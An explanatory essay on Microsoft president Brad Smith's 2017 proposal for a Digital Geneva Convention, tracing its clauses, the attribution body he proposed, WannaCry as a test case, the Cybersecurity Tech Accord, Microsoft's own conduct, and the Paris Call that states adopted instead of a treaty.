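# Brad Smith's Digital Geneva Convention and its use as a model for AI agreements

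## What did Brad Smith ask governments to agree to, and could such a treaty work?

In February 2017, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed a treaty called the Digital Geneva Convention. It would commit governments not to attack civilians through computer networks in peacetime. No such treaty exists, but companies and states have since adopted parts of the plan in non-binding form.

Smith took the name from the Fourth Geneva Convention of August 1949. Its full title, given in Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*, limits it to the protection of civilians in time of war. It forbids warring states and occupying powers from taking civilians hostage, deporting them or attacking civilian hospitals. It binds 196 countries, according to MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?*

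The case for a peacetime counterpart grew out of events in 2014 and 2015. In 2014 hackers crippled Sony Pictures, which had made *The Interview*, a comedy satirising North Korea's leader. The United States blamed North Korea. Smith came to see the attack as a turning point. Earlier state hacking had mostly been spying, but this attack punished a private company for a film.

Governments had meanwhile begun to agree on a few limits. In July 2015 a UN expert group drawn from 20 nations recommended a set of norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that need not be legally binding. One was that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids. That September the United States and China pledged not to conduct or support the theft of companies' intellectual property over computer networks, though the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage between governments.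 The G20 group of large economies endorsed the same principle two months later. American officials and security companies saw fewer attacks from China after the pledge, according to MIT Technology Review, although some experts doubted that it was the cause.

### What states would promise

On 14 February 2017, at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco, Smith (2017) called for a three-part plan in *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention*. States would accept binding rules. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publicly name the governments behind them. Technology companies would sign their own pledge to defend every customer and refuse to help any government carry out attacks, which Smith called acting as a "Digital Switzerland". Much of the plan was older than the speech, which SecurityWeek described as a popular reworking of a June 2016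 paper by Scott Charney, another Microsoft executive.

Unlike the UN norms, Smith's plan would have been legally binding. CircleID (2017) described the aim as turning voluntary norms into legal obligations with a way of enforcing them. In a post of 13 April 2017, Smith (2017) complained that a new declaration by the G7 countries also relied on voluntary restraint.

Smith listed six commitments in February, and the accompanying blog post, Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), added a ban on stealing intellectual property. Two months later, Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* set out a fuller list of ten clauses, which differs from the February version despite the shared title.

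| February 2017 | April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Do not target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure | Do not attack systems whose loss would endanger citizens (hospitals, electricity companies), damage the world economy or cause major global disruption |
| Help companies detect, contain, respond to and recover from attacks | Kept, with explicit support for computer emergency response teams |
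| Report software flaws to the maker; do not stockpile, sell or exploit them | Adopt a clear policy on acquiring, keeping, using and reporting flaws, with a strong mandate to report |
| Develop cyberweapons with restraint; keep them limited, precise and not reusable | Kept, with a duty to hold the weapons securely |
| Prevent the proliferation of cyberweapons | Kept, with a duty to act against those who distribute them |
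| Limit offensive operations to avoid a mass event | Limit offensive operations to avoid mass damage to civilian infrastructure |
| Do not hack to steal intellectual property | Kept, where the aim is commercial advantage |
| (absent) | Do not insert or require "backdoors" in mass-market products |
| (absent) | Do not hack the accounts of journalists and private citizens involved in elections |

The April text no longer included general immunity for private companies. It protects systems according to the harm their loss would cause, and a film studio is hard to fit under any of its headings. So the treaty Microsoft drafted probably would not have covered the attack on Sony, Smith's own leading example.

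The other retreat concerns vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker in. A government stockpiles them when it keeps them secret, even from the software's maker, for its own use. The February wording forbids this outright. The April wording calls only for a policy, and a policy on "retaining" and "using" flaws implies that governments will keep doing both. Smith went back to the stricter wording in May, so he does not seem to have considered the matter settled.

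Neither version bans cyberweapons. A signatory could build them and use them, within limits of precision and scale.

### How naming attackers was meant to deter them

In *Cybersecurity norms for nation-states and the global ICT industry* (June 2016), Microsoft argued that norms were unlikely to be effective without better attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyberattack and usually saying so in public. A state that can plausibly deny an attack faces no penalty for breaking a rule against it.

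Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, another of the April 2017 papers, explains how the remedy would work. Evidence of an attack is scattered among technology providers, telecom operators and victims, so the new organisation would sign agreements with companies to pool it. Over many cases, its analysts would learn to recognise attackers by their methods. Outside experts would review each finding before the organisation published it with the technical evidence. The organisation would take on only the most serious cases, such as attacks on power and water supplies, payment clearing or the internet's core infrastructure. Governments could not veto a report, but they would decide on any punishment.

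Deterrence therefore depends largely on how other governments respond. Publishing who carried out an attack removes the attacker's deniability and gives other governments a legitimate reason to act, and the prospect of their acting makes the next attack less attractive. But the organisation controls only what it publishes. If other governments know who was responsible and still do nothing, the attacker loses little more than some of its reputation.

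Microsoft was also undecided about who should run the attribution body. In February Smith wanted experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. His post of 13 April describes a "public-private group", while the policy paper published the same day describes a non-governmental body, led by the private sector, that would consult government experts as needed. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* noted that Charney's 2016 paper had anticipated that governments might be reluctant to empower outsiders to make politically important findings. But a body that excluded governments would lose their intelligence. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, nonetheless proposed a consortium that would draw on technical and policy experts outside government, which the Internet Governance Project contrasted with Microsoft's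 proposal.

### Atomic inspectors and battlefield medics

Smith described the new attribution body as only "a bit like" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The 2016 paper, which CyberScoop reported on, praised the agency for its technical expertise, its internationally mixed board and its inspectors, who use agreed criteria to verify compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

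The IAEA's expertise carries over to cyberspace well enough, but its inspections do not. IAEA inspectors visit sites that a state has declared, under an agreement it has signed, and count material that is scarce and hard to make. They can discover a breach before anyone has built a bomb. Smith's organisation would start work after an attack, using data from the victims, with no right to enter the suspect's premises. Governments also created the IAEA and sit on its board, so its findings reach people with the power to act on them. Even so, North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later.

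In February Smith said that governments in 1949 could not protect civilians without a private organisation, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and that the technology industry should now play a similar part. He developed the idea in a speech at the UN in Geneva in November 2017 (Waterman, 2017, *Microsoft's Smith adds 'cyber Red Cross' to his 'digital Geneva Convention' call*). He went back to the battle of Solferino in 1859, where the slaughter moved the businessman Henri Dunant to campaign for treating army medics as neutrals. In exchange for protection, medics took on a duty to treat the wounded of every army, and Smith argued that companies should accept the same bargain.

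The legal scholar Jeutner (2019), in *The Digital Geneva Convention*, calls the comparison imperfect because technology companies are neither neutral nor free of the profit motive. Microsoft also differs from a medic because it repairs flaws in products that it sold. The proposal also gives companies conflicting roles. The ICRC generally keeps what it learns about violations confidential, because it could lose access to prisoners and the wounded if it made public accusations. Under the April plan, the companies that help the victims would also supply the evidence for accusing the attacker, so an accused government would have little reason to regard them as medics.

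The ICRC's approach is narrower. In *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, two of its advisers, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), describe a digital version of the red cross painted on a hospital roof, which would make existing protections under the law of war visible on computer networks. Technology companies would help display the emblem but would not carry it themselves. The ICRC had unveiled a prototype for humanitarian and health organisations by July 2026, according to *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (Burkhalter, 2026). The emblem still needs the support of diplomats and the technology industry, according to *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* (Foulkes, 2026).

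### The CyberPeace Institute

The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental body in Geneva, is the closest thing anyone has built to the organisation Smith proposed. Its September 2019 launch statement, *CyberPeace Institute to Support Victims Harmed by Escalating Conflicts in Cyberspace* (Mandel, 2019), names Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation as the initial funders and lists Smith among the eight members of the executive board. The institute set out to help victims recover, analyse attacks and their harm, and promote international rules.

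*New NGO Providing Aid to Cyberattack Victims Spotlights the Real Life Impacts* (Heilweil, 2019) reported that the institute wanted to stay neutral and had no plan to attribute attacks to any state or group, though its published findings might help others to do so. This is nearly the reverse of the 2017 design, in which the organisation would identify attackers and leave the care of victims to others. The institute also has no treaty behind it, so no government is obliged to give it evidence or respond to it.

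The change gave the institute a more believable claim to the Red Cross's role. Its president, Marietje Schaake, told Heilweil that no founding company would provide more than a third of the money, and that the founding companies held a minority of board seats. Schaake also played down the comparison, given the Red Cross's size and its work in wartime. More recently, Digital Watch's *CyberPeace Institute* describes a body that helps civil society groups detect and respond to threats and lobbies for better rules. This work is useful, but it puts no direct pressure on a government planning an attack.

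### WannaCry as a test case

The WannaCry attack, three months after Smith's speech, is a test case for his proposal. On 12 May 2017, the malicious software began to spread among Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom in Bitcoin, though paying did not unlock the files. It disabled hundreds of thousands of machines in some 150 countries and put lives at risk in British hospitals.

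WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had exploited for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue, according to Washington Post reporting that Schneier cites in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. The NSA told Microsoft only when it could no longer prevent a leak, as Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) recounts. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, and a group called the Shadow Brokers put the stolen tool online. Two months after the patch was issued, many computers still lacked it.

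The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. Security researchers almost immediately used shared code and rare North Korean internet addresses to link the attack to Lazarus, the hacking group they also tied to the Sony attack. According to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*, the press reported in June that the NSA had blamed North Korea, British officials did so publicly in October, and the United States followed in December. At a White House briefing on 19 December, Thomas Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed.

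Two governments would have broken Smith's rules. North Korea released a weapon that was neither limited nor precise, and it caused the kind of mass event that the sixth commitment is meant to prevent. It is less clear whether the attack "targeted" hospitals, because Bossert thought the damage depended on whose defences were weak, not on whom the attackers had chosen. The United States had kept a flaw secret and exploited it, built a weapon that others could reuse, and lost control of that weapon.

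Most of the treaty's benefit would have come from American compliance, even if North Korea had not signed. Had the NSA reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have repaired it years earlier, and far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in May 2017. But this holds only for the February wording. The United States already had a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* Schneier quotes the NSA's director as putting the share it disclosed at 91 percent. Washington could have argued that this fully met the April clause, even with EternalBlue among the 9 percent it did not disclose.

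Smith drew the stricter conclusion within days of the attack. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he likened the theft to the American military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles, and he again asked that governments be required to report flaws and not stockpile them. Bossert replied in December that the NSA bore no blame, and that Smith now better understood why the government kept about a tenth of the flaws it found.

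An independent attribution body would have made less difference. It might have published the technical link to Lazarus by the summer, but showing that the North Korean leadership had ordered the attack would have been harder. Bossert agreed that the code alone could not show this, and said that the American finding drew on classified material, some of which he could not share. When a reporter asked what the consequence for North Korea would be, he conceded that the United States had little room left to apply pressure. North Korea, the country the body would most have needed to deter, was already under almost every available sanction.

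### Objections and replies

Lawyers objected to the name from the start. Gurova (2017) found that the six principles only slightly resembled the law of war, which Smith said should be their basis. The Geneva Conventions apply once fighting has begun and are meant to limit the suffering it causes. An army has a reason to comply, since it wants its own wounded and prisoners spared. A peacetime treaty has to forbid the attack itself. Smith replied that he wanted to fill this gap in peacetime protection, because treaties have protected civilians in war since 1949 and states now attack them in peace. That is a fair argument for a treaty, but it doesn't justify using the Geneva Conventions as the model. Microsoft's own April paper cites as precedents the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are arms control agreements that depend on inspection.

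Jeutner's main complaint is that Microsoft portrayed cyberspace as lawless. He points to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations in peace and war. He adds that the call for an attribution body overlooks existing legal mechanisms. A government accused of breaking existing law could also cite the demand for a new treaty as proof that there was no rule to break. The World Economic Forum's *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), however, argues that existing agreements are too vague to restrain anyone and leave other states no recourse after a violation. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, but states have not agreed how much digital disruption amounts to force, and the *Tallinn Manual* binds no one. This favours more precise rules, but does not show that they must come in a single treaty.

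A harder problem is that espionage and attacks begin in the same way. An intruder who has entered a power company's network to read its files can often also shut it down, and American intelligence used EternalBlue for years before it was used in WannaCry. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, and no major power is likely to accept one. The April paper avoids part of the problem by judging an operation by its effects, or, for stolen trade secrets, by its purpose, as the US–China pledge does. This doesn't help with the duty to report flaws, because a government that reports a flaw loses the spying it makes possible. Bossert also mentioned that the flaws the government keeps sometimes help it work out who is behind other attacks. A strict ban on stockpiling might therefore weaken the attribution on which the rest of Smith's plan depends.

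Mikko Hypponen, chief security officer of the Finnish company F-Secure, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that such a treaty was plausible but not close, because states still expected to gain a great deal from offensive tools. He thought limits would eventually come, as they had for nuclear weapons. The US–China pledge is the best evidence for his optimism, but it covered one narrow practice between two governments. States may be most willing to give up operations they rarely carry out. Attacks on critical infrastructure are rare, as CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* observes, and other kinds of operation pose greater risks to stability.

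Finally, how easily compliance can be verified differs from rule to rule. A large attack leaves victims and traces, so outsiders can often check after the fact whether someone broke the ban on attacking hospitals. Getting states to accept the result is difficult. Australia reserves attribution to its own "sole discretion", according to the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, and international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence. EU Cyber Direct has charted how several governments also separate the technical finding from the political decision to announce it and from the legal judgment that a state is responsible. Smith's experts could have supplied only the technical finding.

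The ban on stockpiling would be even harder to verify. To outsiders, a government that has kept a flaw secret looks the same as one that never found it, and no inspector can count copies of a file. The public learned of the EternalBlue exploit because somebody stole it.

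## What did technology companies promise, and can they be neutral rule-makers?

In the San Francisco speech, Smith summed up the industry's part of his plan, the "Digital Switzerland" pledge, as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". Companies would promise to protect customers everywhere and never to help a government attack them.

The reasoning was partly commercial. Smith argued that every government needs computer systems it can trust, and that it can trust them only if it knows the industry protects everyone and attacks no one. A government that suspects a foreign supplier of working for a rival's spies has good reason to buy elsewhere.

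The Swiss comparison is loose. A neutral state helps neither side in other countries' wars, whereas Smith's companies would help whoever was under attack. In *Digital Switzerlands*, the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2019) reads the comparison as also implying that the companies are the equals of the countries that try to regulate them. Smith did not put it that way in the speech, though he said that Microsoft, with employees from 157 countries, felt like the United Nations of information technology.

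### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

In April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a public pledge based on the industry part of Smith's plan. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord contains four commitments:

- Protect all users and customers from cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motive, and design products with security as a priority.
- Oppose attacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, by guarding products against tampering and by refusing to help governments launch such attacks.
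- Give users, customers and developers the information and tools to protect themselves, and help governments and civil society build up their own defences.
- Work with other companies and with researchers to disclose software flaws, share warnings and respond to attacks.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's launch announcement listed Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Oracle, Dell, SAP and Nokia among the signatories. LinkedIn was listed separately, although Microsoft owned it. Apple, Google and Amazon were not on the list.

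In *Big Tech Hits the Diplomatic Circuit*, Gorwa and Peez (2020) counted 110 members of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord as of July 2019. Google had still not joined, and no member came from China, Russia or Israel. By 2026 the accord had 150 members, 60 percent of them in North America, according to its *Year 8 Report*.

These gaps weaken a pledge not to help governments with attacks, because a government can go to a company that has not signed. In 2018, two of the largest cloud providers had not signed. A promise of neutrality is also less convincing when nearly all the companies making it come from the United States and Europe.

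### How the promise became narrower

Smith's original formula had no exceptions, but later versions did.

| Version | What companies would refuse to do |
|---|---|
| Smith's speech, February 2017 | Attack anyone, or assist in attacking anyone, "anywhere, at any time" |
| Smith at the UN, November 2017 | "help any government attack anyone anywhere" |
| The accord, April 2018 | Help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises" |
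| The group's own summary of its values | "Knowingly" undermine the security of the online environment |

The word "innocent" makes the biggest difference. As Gorwa and Peez point out, the accord does not stop a company from helping one state attack another. A signatory could help its government break into a foreign army's computers without breaking its promise. The accord also does not define "innocent", so it is unclear whether it protects a telephone company that carries both military and civilian traffic. In one respect, though, the 2018 text is broader than the two promises in the speech, which covered only customers. It also covers people who have never bought anything from a signatory.

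The summary of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord includes the qualifier "knowingly", but the accord itself does not. The qualifier matters most for cloud companies, which often do not know what customers do with the computers they rent.

In his 2017 plan, Smith wanted companies to promise software repairs, or patches, to all customers everywhere. The accord does not mention patches, and its signatories promise only to "strive" to protect their customers.

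Gorwa and Peez point out that the accord also does not address government demands for user data. A government that wants a foreigner's emails can often compel the company to hand them over instead of hacking anything. In the United States, a secret court can issue these orders. For the person whose emails the government reads, the result is much the same as being hacked.

In a later statement on offensive cyber operations, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord made the exception for governments more explicit. The group rejects "hack back", in which a company retaliates outside its own network. But it treats government-led disruption separately and accepts that this may include "lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". Disruption can mean disabling other people's computers, so helping with it is hard to reconcile with zero percent offence.

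Smith had not been entirely strict about this himself. In the 2017 speech he boasted that Microsoft had gone to court to take control of 60 internet domains that state-backed attackers were using. Most people would call that defence, but it shows that a company sometimes has to interfere with somebody else's equipment to protect its customers, and that the line between defence and offence was never as clear as the slogan implied.

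### Membership, reporting and enforcement

A secretariat runs the group, but neither the accord nor the 2026 report contains an admission test, a way to check compliance or a procedure for expelling a member. Gorwa and Peez noticed that two original signatories, CA Technologies and Symantec, had disappeared from the group's website without explanation by July 2019, and that Sharp had appeared on it without any announcement.

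They compare the accord with the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies make commitments on privacy and censorship. The initiative's charter requires an independent assessment of each company every two years, while the accord's signatories promise only to report publicly on their progress.

The signatories do publish annual reports, but the 2026 one mostly covers joint statements, consultations and events, and does not show whether each member kept its promises. Its "thermometer" for the state of international cybersecurity measures the behaviour of governments and criminals, not the signatories. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's sixth annual report put the reading at 101 degrees. The 2026 reading was 95, even though the group thought conditions had worsened, because it had changed the scale to reflect that cyber operations had become a normal part of war. The readings are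 therefore of little use for comparing years.

SecurityWeek complained in 2018 that the accord consisted of "fine words with no defined deliverables". The members did not agree on what they had joined. Gorwa and Peez found that ESET and Gigamon, two security companies, described it as an effort to fight cybercrime, while another company, KoolSpan, compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. Gorwa and Peez acknowledge that a loose text can be useful because it attracts more companies and can become stricter later, but after eight years the four commitments have not become stricter.

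### What the group has done

Most of the group's work has been advocacy. In March 2023 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord published principles on "cyber mercenaries", which it defined as companies, and occasionally individuals, that develop and sell hacking tools and services to clients who use them in ways that violate human rights and undermine democratic principles. Under this definition, a company that sells the same tools for lawful police work could argue that it is not a cyber mercenary. Still, the signatories had something to lose on this subject, because hacking companies profit from flaws in the signatories' products.

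In 2025 the group worked on the same subject through the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. It urged governments to make their oversight bodies independent and to report in a standard format. In December it also contributed to a consultation on guidelines for the hacking industry itself. The group's 2026 report cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that governments had changed their behaviour after endorsing the process's code of practice.

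In February 2026 the group asked governments to share the cost of the CVE Program, a public catalogue of known software flaws that has depended heavily on American funding. In March it called on the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to align its members' cybersecurity regulations. It has also published recommendations on AI agents and is working on a "Blueprint for Global Cyber Stability", with proposals on critical infrastructure, supply chains and responding to attacks across borders. The CVE proposal would benefit almost everyone who uses a computer. But nearly all of this is advice to others, and it is little evidence of whether signatories have ever refused a government's request for help with an attack.

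### Why critics distrust rules promoted by companies

Scholars use the term "norm entrepreneur" for a person or organisation that campaigns for others to adopt a new norm. Companies have often done this within their own industries, for example with codes of conduct on corruption or the environment. Hurel and Lobato (2018), in *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, found Microsoft unusual because it was also trying to change how states behave.

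Gorwa and Peez suspect that Microsoft's motives were largely commercial. In 2007 Microsoft became the first company to take part in PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' data from technology companies. The public learned of it in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked, when Microsoft was advertising that its customers' privacy was its priority. That December, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter demanding limits on government surveillance, and Smith likened government snooping to malicious software.

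On this reading, the 2017 campaign was another step in repairing the damage. Microsoft had accepted stricter standards for itself, so it had an interest in holding its competitors to them too. Smith said much the same in 2018, when he described the accord as a way to "create a floor" and avoid a race to the bottom.

Smaller companies had more to gain from the association. Telefónica described itself as "among leading tech companies" in its announcement, and the antivirus company Bitdefender mentioned the important players it was joining. Half the information security companies in the accord issued a statement about joining, compared with 29 percent of the other members. But Facebook, Oracle and Cisco issued none, and Gorwa and Peez concede that this is odd if the accord was only a publicity exercise.

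A commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad. A company that makes money from trust has a reason to keep its promises, at least where customers would notice if it broke them. But any help a company gives an intelligence agency is normally secret, so reputation is a weak substitute for an outside check in the area that matters most here.

Another complaint is that Smith's rules ask more of governments than of the companies that make the software. Hurel and Lobato report that sceptics attribute some of the vulnerabilities to reliance on insecure products. The treaty Smith proposed in 2017 would have required governments to report the flaws they found. Under the accord, software companies promise to prioritise security, but they accept no deadline for repairs and no duty to compensate customers. In a case like WannaCry, Smith's proposals would have restrained the NSA but left Microsoft's liability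 for the flaw unchanged.

The group's 2026 call for regulatory alignment raises a similar doubt. The group argued that conflicting rules make scarce security experts spend time on duplicate paperwork, and it denied wanting lower standards. The argument is plausible, but alignment would also save the signatories money.

A more basic objection is that companies have no public mandate. Eichensehr asks whether their lack of democratic attributes makes their power illegitimate. If companies want to be treated like states, she suggests, perhaps they should also accept the public-law duties that bind governments. In the chapter *Cyber-Norms Entrepreneurship?*, Hurel and Lobato (2020) note that private groups can make rules that affect the wider public without the transparency and accountability people expect of governments. This concern applies more to Microsoft's campaign for a treaty than to the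 accord, which binds only the companies that sign it. However, according to Gorwa and Peez, the accord gave civil society no role.

Eichensehr also warns that neutrality can turn into passivity. A company anxious to stay on good terms with every government may fail to object when one of them attacks its users.

### The case for giving companies a role

Smith argued that private companies are involved whether they want to be or not. They own the undersea cables, data centres and devices through which attacks pass, and they are usually the first to respond. In an April 2017 post, Smith called them "the owners and operators of cyberspace". They also hold much of the evidence. Microsoft was then scanning 200 billion emails a month for malicious software, and it could warn customers that a state had attacked them.

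Eggenschwiler and Kulesza (2020), in *Non-State Actors as Shapers of Customary Standards*, add that states have been reluctant to say where they think the limits lie. Proposals from companies and other non-state groups can prompt states to respond, and over time those responses may contribute to international custom.

All of this makes a good case for consulting companies and relying on their evidence, but it doesn't show that they should decide the rules. Hurel and Lobato make a similar distinction, saying that people readily accept technology companies as technical experts but are much less comfortable with them as participants in diplomacy. Owning the network doesn't make a company impartial either, since ownership is one reason it has so much at stake.

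### How neutral has Microsoft been?

Microsoft's own conduct is a good test of the pledge, because Smith proposed it and Microsoft led the effort to recruit other companies.

In October 2018, six months after the accord, Smith wrote that Microsoft would keep supplying technology to the American military. The next month the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $480 million for augmented-reality headsets, and some employees later demanded that the company cancel it. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total.

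The headsets are compatible with the accord, which concerns only cyberattacks. The accord is less clear about the cloud contracts. The Pentagon includes Cyber Command, which took part in American operations against Iran, according to the accord's 2026 report. If a military unit uses rented computers to plan an attack, it is hard to say whether the company that owns them has helped to launch it. Even if the company has, the accord forbids such help only when the targets are innocent. The contracts are much harder to reconcile with the idea of a Digital Switzerland, since a government hostile to the United States has little reason to regard one of the Pentagon's main suppliers as neutral.

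Microsoft's help to Ukraine is easier to judge. Hours before the Russian invasion of February 2022, the company detected new destructive software aimed at Ukrainian computers and warned the government. It then shared intelligence about attacks on civilian and military targets, and helped move government data to data centres abroad. By November 2022 Smith valued its total support, including what it had promised for 2023, at more than $400 million.

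This fits the accord's pledge to protect governments as well as individuals and companies, since Microsoft was defending a customer from attack. But unlike the medics in Smith's Red Cross comparison, Microsoft took a side in the war by condemning the invasion and, in March 2022, suspending new sales in Russia. The accord allows this too, because it doesn't require signatories to sell to everyone.

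The hardest case is Israel. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that it would continue its work to protect Israel from cyberattacks.

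Whether Microsoft had broken the pledge before September depends on what counts as a cyberattack. Recording calls on a telephone network that a state already controls may not involve breaking into anything. If the recording was a cyberattack, many of its targets were surely innocent citizens, and Microsoft had been storing the results. The company could reply that it had not helped launch any attack, or that it had not known what the unit was storing.

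Microsoft's decision to withdraw the services is easier to reconcile with the accord, since the company kept defending Israel's systems while refusing to support the surveillance. It also avoided the passivity that Eichensehr warned about, though it acted only after journalists had exposed the surveillance. Microsoft justified the decision by citing its terms of service and its opposition to mass surveillance, and the accord's 2026 report does not discuss the case.

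## What have states accepted instead of a treaty?

On 23 June 2017, four months after Smith's speech, a new round of the UN expert group ended without a report. The General Assembly had asked the group, now drawn from 25 states, to study how international law applies to what states do on computer networks. Four days later NotPetya, destructive software that the United States and Britain later blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, cites a White House estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage.

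The experts had split over three points of law. The American member, Michele Markoff, wanted the report to confirm that states have a right of self-defence against cyberattacks, that they may take countermeasures, and that the law of war applies to cyber operations. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, such as breaking into an attacker's servers, that a state may commit to make another state stop breaking the law. In *Explanation of Position* (2017), Markoff concluded that the states refusing to affirm these points believed they could act in cyberspace without limits.

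The objectors were Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017). Only Cuba explained its objection publicly. It argued that the draft equated malicious hacking with armed attack, and that applying the law of war would legitimise military action in cyberspace. Lawyers usually reply that the law of war limits how states fight whether or not they had any right to start, so mentioning it does not endorse military action. Just Security also suggested that the objectors may have seen little use in a right to respond to attacks they could not reliably trace, and that some may have wanted to deny Western governments a legal justification for retaliating against them.

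CFR's *The Year in Review* (2017) recorded two explanations for the collapse: either the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the text until Cuba held out at the last moment, or their differences had made failure inevitable. The group's chair, Karsten Geier, told diplomats that October that the experts had broadly agreed on practical steps, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 19th meeting* (2017). But he had spent weeks after the final session offering compromises without winning everyone over, which makes a last-minute accident unlikely.

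Governments that could not agree to restate existing law in a voluntary report were hardly ready to sign a treaty. They also disagreed about whether they wanted one. Russia had proposed a cyber arms control treaty in 1998, while the United States and its allies preferred to rely on existing law and voluntary norms. Western governments also tend to see proposals for broader UN rules as a step towards regulating online speech. Smith's call for a binding treaty was closer to Russia's position than to that of the United States, though he wanted very different rules.

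### The Paris Call

Microsoft then backed a more modest plan, a political declaration led by France. According to Ruhl and colleagues, a declaration was one of the ideas that followed Smith's speech, and Microsoft found a willing partner in the French government. President Emmanuel Macron launched the declaration as the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. Several of its principles come from the UN expert group's 2013 and 2015 reports, and another comes from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a private panel of 26 experts.

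Supporters of the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call* declare themselves willing to work together to:

1. Prevent, and recover from, attacks that do serious or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure.
2. Protect the "public core" of the internet, such as the system that matches website names to addresses.
3. Get better at preventing foreign interference in elections through hacking.
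4. Prevent the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage.
5. Find ways to stop malicious tools from spreading.
6. Make digital products more secure, from design to disposal and throughout the supply chain.
7. Encourage good security habits, or "cyber hygiene".
8. Stop companies and other private groups from hacking back.
9. Promote international norms and measures that build confidence between states.

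The introduction also affirms that the whole UN Charter and the law of war apply in cyberspace, which is close to what the expert group had failed to agree on in 2017. France could get this accepted because it didn't need consensus, and states that disagreed didn't join.

The Paris Call is much weaker than the treaty Smith wanted, even where the subject is the same.

| Smith's plan, 2017 | The Paris Call, 2018 |
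|---|---|
| A binding treaty | Dropped: a voluntary declaration |
| Do not target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure | Softened: cooperate to prevent serious harm to people and critical infrastructure |
| Help companies detect, respond to and recover from attacks | Survives in general terms |
| Report software flaws; do not stockpile them | Softened: encourage responsible disclosure, with nothing on stockpiling |
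| Develop cyberweapons with restraint | Dropped |
| Prevent the proliferation of cyberweapons | Softened: "develop ways" to prevent it |
| Limit offensive operations to avoid a mass event | Softened: a condemnation of indiscriminate or systemic harm |
| Do not hack to steal intellectual property | Survives as a shared aim, for theft with a commercial purpose |
| No backdoors in mass-market products (added in April) | Dropped |
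| Do not hack journalists or citizens involved in elections (added in April) | Changed: a general principle on election interference, with nothing on journalists |
| An independent body to identify attackers | Dropped |
| Companies refuse to help governments attack | Dropped: a principle against private hacking back instead |

The biggest change is in what states promise. Under Smith's treaty, they would have promised not to attack civilians. Supporters of the Paris Call condemn such attacks and promise to help prevent them, but none of its nine principles expressly commits a government to give up any of its own operations.

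The Paris Call has only one sentence on software flaws, which encourages "responsible and coordinated disclosure". Signing it would not have required the NSA to disclose EternalBlue any sooner. Microsoft asked more of governments even in its weaker April 2017 clause.

States have accepted nothing like the attribution body Smith proposed. Supporters do welcome impartial and independent help for victims, the part of Smith's plan modeled on the Red Cross. The CyberPeace Institute set out to provide roughly that kind of help a year later.

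The principle on hacking back covers private groups that hack for their own purposes or for other private groups. It doesn't cover a company that hacks on behalf of a government, which is the kind of help Smith wanted companies to refuse under his "Digital Switzerland" idea.

### Who signed, and who did not

Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) counted 370 supporters of the Paris Call on launch day, including 51 governments. Ruhl and colleagues give higher launch figures of 67 countries, 358 companies and 139 civil society organisations, which probably include some that joined in the following days or weeks. A year later the total had passed 1,000, including 74 states, according to Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019). In April 2025 the Paris Call's website, *For trust and security in cyberspace*, listed 81 states, 706 companies, 390 civil society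 organisations and 36 local governments and other public authorities. Almost all the growth came in the first three years.

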